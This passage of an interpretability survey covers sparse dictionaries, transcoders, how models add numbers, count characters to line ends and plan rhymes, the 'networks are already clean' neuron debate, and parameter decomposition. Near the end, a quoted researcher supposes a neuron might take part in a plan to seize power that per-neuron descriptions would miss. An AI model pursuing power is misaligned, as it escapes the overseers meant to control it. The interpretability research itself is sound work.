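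The main problem was the dictionary, whose directions were often substantially wrong. The encoder also makes errors, and more training data did not remove them. The success with the true dictionary shows that the activations still contained the information, even though there were more features than dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, theory suggests that a nonlinear method can recover 100 active features out of a million from about 920 dimensions, if the directions are suitable. Many transformers have several thousand dimensions.

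We don't know how far this result applies to language models, where nobody has a list of the true features. When the team applied the older method to Gemma-2-2B, the method's features gave an average accuracy of 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tasks did not withhold any combinations, so the results show that the method is practical at this scale but provide little evidence about unfamiliar combinations. Encoder errors could be one reason adding adjectives to "shovel" switches off some of its features, but researchers would need a similar test on real text to find out.

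### Causal effects and useful descriptions

The best argument that a network computes with dictionary features is that changing them changes what the model does, often in the way you would expect from their labels. Replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones led Haiku to answer "Sacramento". A reader of the Apollo Research post proposes using such interventions to test for features that reflect only the data, since changing a pattern the network doesn't use should not affect its output.

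Interventions are less helpful for deciding whether a network uses separate or combined features. Suppose the network uses only colour, but the dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" features. Suppressing "red square" still removes some red, so the output changes as the label predicts, even though shape is irrelevant. To discover that shape is irrelevant, a researcher has to suspect that colour is the real variable, then compare the two features and see that they have the same effect.

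Another reader argues that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides the right concepts differently from the network, because researchers may be able to work out the network's own division from what later layers do with the features. One of the post's authors replies that the same argument would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. The author thinks a decomposition should itself work out the network's features from its later computation.

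The reader answers that concepts are much easier to recognise in a dictionary than in neurons, and that combined features do not misrepresent the network. The network does not compute in human terms, so any description of its computation is a translation. If "red square" and "red circle" cover all the red objects, we can work out the influence of "red" from their influences together. On this view, knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a great achievement, even without knowing how it divides them up.

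The objection still applies when the aim is to state an algorithm, because someone has to find out that colour is the variable before adding up the influences. Adding them up also requires a complete list of the features that share a variable, and absorption makes that list hard to compile. For "starts with S", the list would have to include the feature for "short", which looks like an ordinary word detector. A dictionary can still be useful for finding out what a model represents or for steering it, even though other dictionaries would work equally well.

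One of the post's authors agrees that it is "not a knockdown argument". The post concerns methods that study each layer's activations in isolation, and it recommends using information about the rest of the network. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) does this by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to preserve the network's output. Its training runs gave consistent results, but with only two seeds.

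Transcoders also use more information, since they have to predict an MLP's output from its input. But they can still pick up patterns that the network doesn't use. One reader gives the example of an MLP that only rotates its input. If the data lie on a complicated curve, a transcoder would learn a feature for each small segment of the curve, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point. The post's authors agree that standard transcoders share many of the SAE's problems, so the attribution graphs built from them do too. They suggest decomposing the network's weights instead, which the section "Neurons and weight components as alternative units" describes.

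## Procedures recovered in language models: addition, counting and rhyme

For a few narrow tasks, including adding numbers, deciding where to end a line of text and completing a rhyme, researchers have found some of the variables a language model computes with and can partly explain how the model uses them. No one can list all of a model's variables. We can judge each explanation by the first three requirements for an algorithmic account set out earlier: named variables, known operations and a stated range of inputs.

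### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Two paths lead to the answer:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "add a number ending in 9" leads to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

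The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can find the answer without carrying a digit if its estimate is close. When the team asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same two paths.

The variables here have clear names. The team calls the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features because each gives the result for one kind of pair of numbers, as people memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The graph covers a single prompt, but the team also recorded how active the features were on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

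The feature for 6 + 9 is active in many contexts other than written sums. For example, Haiku predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Researchers still don't know how the model determines that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add.

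### Heuristics, helices and circles

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described addition in open models quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they examined individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. In this account, there is no ordered procedure, and the right answer scores highest because many such neurons raise its score.

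Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave the same 10,000 sums to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. They found that the models represent each number on a helix, a spiral that goes round at several frequencies, and add by combining two helices with a version of the Clock algorithm. IAIFI describes this process as "fully verified" by interventions. That seems too strong, since in the small networks that do modular addition, researchers knew that the position of the sum appeared on a circle well before anyone could explain how the neurons put it there.

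Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for those neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not go half-way round a circle of months, even though it represents the months on one.

To find where this happens, they searched for small groups of directions that encode one variable, such as the starting month, and copied the values along those directions from one prompt to another. If they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests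 that this MLP combines the two inputs. They could not reliably detect a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

They then swapped results between different tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, and copying from "six months after August" into a sum tended to make it answer 14. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the swaps from such questions it had computed the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Its mistake therefore often comes later, when it converts the sum to a month.

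The model represents these sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 adds 6 and 9 to get 5, and the circle with period 2 adds 0 and 1 to get 1, which means the sum is odd. The circle with period 100 could distinguish 95 from every other number up to 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The circles with shorter periods make up for this lack of precision. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that track odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

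Most of the work in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. Llama's MLPs differ from the simple kind described earlier because each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $h$:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)\, d_i$$

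SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ give two readings of neuron $i$'s input, which determine its response, and $d_i$ is the direction in which it writes. On questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting point and the other for the number to add. In one neuron, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron's output is therefore strong for 15:00 plus six hours, much like an entry in Haiku's lookup table.

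Each neuron writes to the plane of one circle. The contributions of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the position of the sum. This holds across four tasks.

The account still has gaps. With only the 28 neurons, the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues have probably missed some neurons for the larger circles. They also don't explain how the model converts 14 to February. To change the model's answers by moving the sum around the circles, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in a footnote to its post about the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

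| Account | Models | Variables | Operation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rough size, last digit | Lookup for each kind of pair | One sum traced, features checked on 10,000 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Several open models | Simple patterns in the numbers | Each pattern favours matching answers | Short arithmetic prompts |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Positions on a helix | Combination of two helices | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 |
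| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Positions on six circles | Products in 28 neurons, added together | Sums of numbers from 1 to 100, months, days, hours |

These accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. A number's last digit is its position on the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum looks like a heuristic by itself, but its output is also part of the vector that represents the sum's position on that circle. Haiku's estimate of the sum's rough size may correspond to the circles with longer periods, although Haiku is a different model and might make the estimate another way.

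Researchers still disagree about whether to call this an algorithm. The neurons in Llama fall into groups by period, and each group computes a definite quantity, so "bag" understates how organised they are. But Nikankin and colleagues' description is right in that the groups work side by side, rather than adding a column and then carrying a digit as taught in school.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

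Emails, old books and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to learn when to end a line. This is hard because tokens vary in length and the model receives no character counts. Suppose the maximum is 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits. But adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

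Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a paper first published in October 2025, explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They describe five steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They allow about four characters per token and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head covers a different range, and their outputs add up. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with heads from the second layer.
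2. Together, these heads place the count on a curve. The team averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting line through activation space. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them.
3. At each line break, the model represents the length of the line that has just ended on a similar curve. Later attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare the current count with this width.
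4. Several boundary heads, each most sensitive to a different distance from the end of the line, together give the number of characters remaining.
5. The model compares this number with the length of the word it is about to output.

The third step is the most surprising. Imagine that both curves are circles, with the count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and the width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. If a boundary head rotates the count by a further $\theta\varepsilon$ before comparing the two, its attention score is proportional to

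$$\cos\big(\theta\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

The score is highest when $k - i = \varepsilon$, so the head attends most strongly to the previous line break when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. The modular-addition network uses the same kind of comparison to score its candidate answers. If the model stored the count and the width each as an amount along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product of 42 and 50 is larger than that of 12 and 20, although eight characters remain in both cases.

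The real curves have more than two dimensions, which lets the model distinguish neighbouring counts without using very large activations. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but after a boundary head transforms them, the vectors for a count and the width slightly above it have a similarity close to 1. The model needs several of these heads because a single one would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining.

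The last step is simple because the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. For "tin", the remaining space minus the length is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. For "aluminum", it is 8 − 9 = −1, so the line should end. Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real text and got an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

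Researchers tested the account by changing the model's count. When they replaced the activations in the six dimensions with their average values for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to end the line. Removing those dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

They also used what they had learned to make the model mispredict line breaks. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend instead to "@@" in records of changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the text about aluminum, without changing the length of the lines, drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly pairs common in code, disrupted the prediction severely.

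This example comes closest in this section to a full account. It names the variables, gives an operation for each step and covers many inputs, since the team tested it on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. But those inputs don't include everything the model might read, as the "@@" example shows. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the model combines the lengths of several previous lines into one width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

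### What the features missed

The same team had started with an attribution graph, whose features included "35 to 55 characters into the line", "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and "the next word would not fit". These features all describe the computation correctly. Ten features for the current count, with two or three active at a time, reproduce the curve well.

The graph did not make it obvious that the ten features belong to one variable, or that the connections between the count and width features follow one rule. If there were also ten features for the width, an explanation of each boundary head would have to cover 100 feature pairs. In the description that uses curves, the head just rotates one curve by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of reading the feature version a "complexity tax".

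But the researchers doubt they could have found the curves without the features. They had first tried training classifiers to detect the relevant quantities, which failed partly because they did not know that the model represents the count and the line width separately. The features showed them which variables to look for. They then had to run the model on specially prepared text to find out what each feature did, since the usual examples of text that activates a feature suggested only that the features had something to do with line breaks.

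T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the study on open models. It reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. SAE features in these models also respond to particular ranges of positions, but T-Tech found that the features' automatically written labels often leave out their role in counting.

To study the problem more generally, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding points from known curves and surfaces. (A manifold, roughly speaking, is a smooth shape such as a curve or the surface of a sphere.) They found three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

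- In *compact capture*, a small group of features is active for every point on the shape. The features act as coordinates, and their activations change smoothly from one point to the next.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own small part of the shape, so different points activate different features.
- In *dilution*, many features cover overlapping parts of different sizes, and several are active at once.

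Which one occurs depends partly on how many features the SAE can use for each input. In the artificial data, compact capture was most common with about four active features and less common with fewer or more.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same research, reports dilution in SAEs trained on real language models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents temperature along a curve. One SAE feature, labelled as cold weather and its effects, is active at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a single variable.

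This may explain some of the instability described in the previous section. There are many ways to divide a curve into overlapping pieces, so two SAEs could learn different features that represent the same curve equally well. It may also explain why steering with one feature often works badly. The feature's direction is straight, so following it far enough leads off the curve, to activations the model would not normally produce. Bhalla and colleagues suggest both explanations, but neither rules out the other causes, such as absorption.

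Their remedy is to group features after training. They record which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, use a statistical model to find groups, and then examine the shape each group forms. Comparing directions alone could miss a group, because features for neighbouring parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The method recovered the known shapes in the artificial data and found new ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

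If this method works reliably, it could turn a long list of features into a shorter list of variables. It would not find the operations the model performs on them, as Goodfire also acknowledges. That limitation matters in Llama, for example, where the months lie on a clear circle but the model uses other circles to add. Someone who had found only the circle of months could easily have inferred the wrong algorithm.

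### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model that writes a rhyming couplet could choose the last word of the second line when it reaches that word, or choose it earlier and write the line to fit. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" contains features that are active on the line break, before the second line begins. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These lead to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The planned word also affects the words before it, because the "rabbit" features on the line break activate features for comparisons, which promote the word "like".

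To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing only the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, so that it led up to "habit".

Researchers also activated the "rabbit" or "green" features at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the next line with the chosen word, and the rest of the line usually suited that word. One published example for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead, so the features may represent the animal as well as the word.

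The planned word is a real variable in these poems, and we know some of its effects. But the graph doesn't show what rule the model uses to choose between "rabbit" and "habit". The team also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

### Planning in smaller models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused it to output that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepared for the word (backward planning).

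The second condition rules out many apparent cases. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may later make it output "Austin". But it would write "is" before the name of any capital, so the "Austin" representation probably doesn't affect its choice of "is".

Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs "accountant". All the models chose "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an", while the two smallest always chose "a".

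Attribution graphs for the largest model contain features for "accountant" that promote "an", partly through other features for choosing the article. Setting these planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a", which is the more common choice. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have such features too, but they often choose the wrong article. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features' activations by five in cases where these models had failed, the models became much more likely to choose "an".

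The results for couplets were weaker. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines. The largest model produced a rhyme for about 60% of them, or about 80% if we count pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

The graphs suggest that the model usually finds the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, features that detect an approaching line end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound, which makes rhyming words more likely. In Haiku's couplet, by contrast, features for specific words were active before the second line began.

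To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strongly activating those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below its usual 60%, so the features affect a word several tokens later, which meets the condition for forward planning.

They then tested whether the model had chosen the earlier words of the line to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, and asked the model to complete each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both. The steering had changed the earlier words, but the changed words did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original ones did, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

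The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, features for a word such as "night" were active slightly before the word appeared. When the researchers activated features like these while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". Few outputs were coherent, contained the word and also adapted the text before it.

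These results don't contradict those for Haiku, since both the models and the tests differ. Lindsey and colleagues showed that changing the planned word changes the line, and gave examples in which the new line fits the new word. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test, measuring whether the new line made the new rhyme easier to reach. We would need to run the stricter test on Haiku to know how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

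## Neurons and weight components as alternative units

The part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers consists largely of 28 neurons, and Feucht and colleagues described it without a feature dictionary. Unlike dictionary features, neurons and weights are parts of the model itself, so an explanation built from them needs no error nodes, and its connections are the ones the model uses. It is less clear whether people can interpret neurons and weights.

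### Which numbers count as neurons

Researchers began using dictionaries partly because circuits made of neurons seemed very large. For example, Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than dictionary features to explain how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute much of this kind of gap to the coordinates used in earlier comparisons. An MLP's output is a sum $\sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $d_i$ is the direction in which it writes. Earlier comparisons used the entries of this sum rather than the activations $a_i$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum has 4,096 entries, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them. The activations are the more natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, while no comparable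 operation singles out the entries of the output.

To test this, they ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored a circuit $C$ by setting every unit outside it to its average value and measuring how strongly the model still preferred the right verb form, written $m(C)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged the units in the circuit and left the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the preference.

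Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP, a better way to estimate each neuron's effect, removed the remaining difference in size. It freezes the nonlinear steps at their values on the current input, as a local replacement model does, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. For example, if a neuron multiplies readings of 3 and 4 to get 12, gradient times value credits each reading with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient credits each reading with 6, so the total equals the output.

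With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The benchmark has only four sentence templates, so this doesn't establish that neurons are as good as SAE features in general. But the SAE circuits could include uninterpretable error terms, which if anything favoured the SAEs.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

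They also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama. Tracing returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups already found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

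The labels are less precise than the diagram suggests. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, so someone has to group them, as people do with supernodes in attribution graphs.

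### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, newspapers covered a much broader claim about neurons. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers never needed to untangle neural networks before studying them. Cammarata works at Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous.

His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

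Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are cases of *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that, and so on. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Under superposition, concepts would instead share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, whether or not they are related. In the toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues, a neuron lowers the loss by firing for two features out of four, and it doesn't matter which two. Cammarata claims that in real networks the two will nearly always be related.

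The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which is a testable claim. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

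Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had originally found almost none that were. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

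The improvement is harder to measure for language models. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. That figure and the 90% come from different models, tools and standards, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the increase comes from better tools and from what he counts as one meaning.

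### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the second of these. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, saying that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

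The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. An algorithmic account needs a rule for when a neuron fires. "V shape" is such a rule because it lets a reader predict which new pictures should activate the neuron. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains how the neuron came to respond as it does, but a reader who knew only the first link could not have predicted the last, so the rule has to list the inputs that activate the neuron.

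Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where one draws the line, particularly for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. He doubts that a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early readers wanted a rough number. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. It uses language models to split a neuron's activating texts into several clusters, such as causation and preposition use, each with its own description.

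One way to make the question less subjective is to look at what a neuron does in the network. A neuron in the delivery-fee program might respond to large baskets and to members. It has two unrelated meanings if we classify it by what activates it, but under the "either" rule it has a single function, which is to detect that delivery is free.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real neuron like this in Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, the kind Arora and colleagues used, covers only what activates the neuron and doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap sampled what neurons add to the residual stream, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases.

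In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also define neurons by their function. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into *modes*. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Their appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more cautious than the essay's title.

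They also tested whether their written descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour:

- Given a description, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text will seldom mention Colorado.
- In a harder test, the language model estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Using these estimates in place of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that could be repaired.
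- The descriptions were also good enough to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

Readable neurons would help most if only a few of them mattered on each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

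inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took that 2.9% as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls but the number rises. The table shows the families of dense models, which have no experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
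| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

According to the same post, Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that processes every token. If we count its neurons, their test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The post is the group's first on the forum LessWrong and had no comments when it appeared in the record of the debate, so others need to check its figures.

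These numbers are compatible with the finding that 200 neurons handled subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two forms of a verb, and held the other neurons at their average values. The later studies set the other neurons to zero and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, which requires grammar, facts and style at the same time.

### From readable neurons to a rule

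Suppose that every neuron had a short, accurate description. We would know more about how they combine than a transcoder can tell us, because the rule for each neuron would be the model's own. In a gated MLP like Llama's, neuron $t$ multiplies two readings of the residual stream, along directions $g_t$ and $u_t$. An earlier neuron $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot g_t) \quad\text{and}\quad a_s\,(d_s \cdot u_t)$$

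to these readings, apart from the rescaling before each layer. Both dot products come straight from the model's weights.

We would still have to work out what the neurons compute as a group. Someone could label all 28 of Llama's addition neurons correctly without noticing that their outputs add up to a position on a circle.

Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader can see what the model draws on, but this again leaves open how the neurons' contributions add up to one answer rather than another.

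Nanda told Hindustan Times that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might also take part in a plan to seize power whenever it fires together with another neuron, for example one for socks. A description based on the first neuron alone wouldn't include this second role. Nobody could check all the combinations either, because 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs on a single token. In the much smaller GPT-2, the dictionary's active features form about 3,000 pairs per token.

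Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. This is plausible for neurons with few strong connections, but nobody has yet shown it for a whole language model. In his essay, Cammarata calls the most optimistic version of the claim highly speculative.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

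Attention layers have no neurons, and a mechanism might use part of one neuron or parts of many. Another group at Goodfire therefore looks for units in the weights. In their approach, parameter decomposition, they write a network's weights as a sum of components and try to make each component a separate mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues set four criteria for the components. They must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Any selection that includes those few should give the right output. Each component should be simple.

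The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, then checked whether the network still worked with only those components. Each component was a full set of weights, so it took up as much memory as the whole network, which limited the method to toy models.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) made the components much smaller. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

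$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Given an input $x$, piece $c$ takes the dot product of $x$ with the direction $v_c$ and multiplies the direction $u_c$ by the result, which gives the output $u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$.

The three features stored in a plane at 120 degrees show how this can separate features in superposition. A matrix takes the three readings, and a ReLU follows. Suppose the matrix is split into three pieces that each take one reading. If only the first feature is active, the ReLU turns the second and third readings into zero, so removing their pieces doesn't change the final output. The network therefore needs one piece for each active feature, even though there are more pieces than dimensions in the plane. A standard factorisation would give two perpendicular pieces, and at least two of the three features would need both. Without the ReLU, all three pieces would matter even when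 only one feature was active, so the right way to split a matrix depends on what comes after it.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The method must learn which pieces each input needs. For every piece, a small additional network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training rewards the network for giving its original output under these conditions, and separately pushes the importances down.

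Removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would be a weaker test, because their effects might cancel. Suppose 100 pieces each contribute 0.1 to an output, half of them positively and half negatively. Removing all of them doesn't change the output. With random multipliers, the effects no longer cancel exactly, and the typical error is about 0.3. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 5, but random sampling will almost never produce that case.

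The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such cases. It chooses the values of $r_c$ that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs, except that a search may miss the worst case, which a proof has to cover. Bushnaq and colleagues also treat the difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces as a component, so that the components sum exactly to the original weights.

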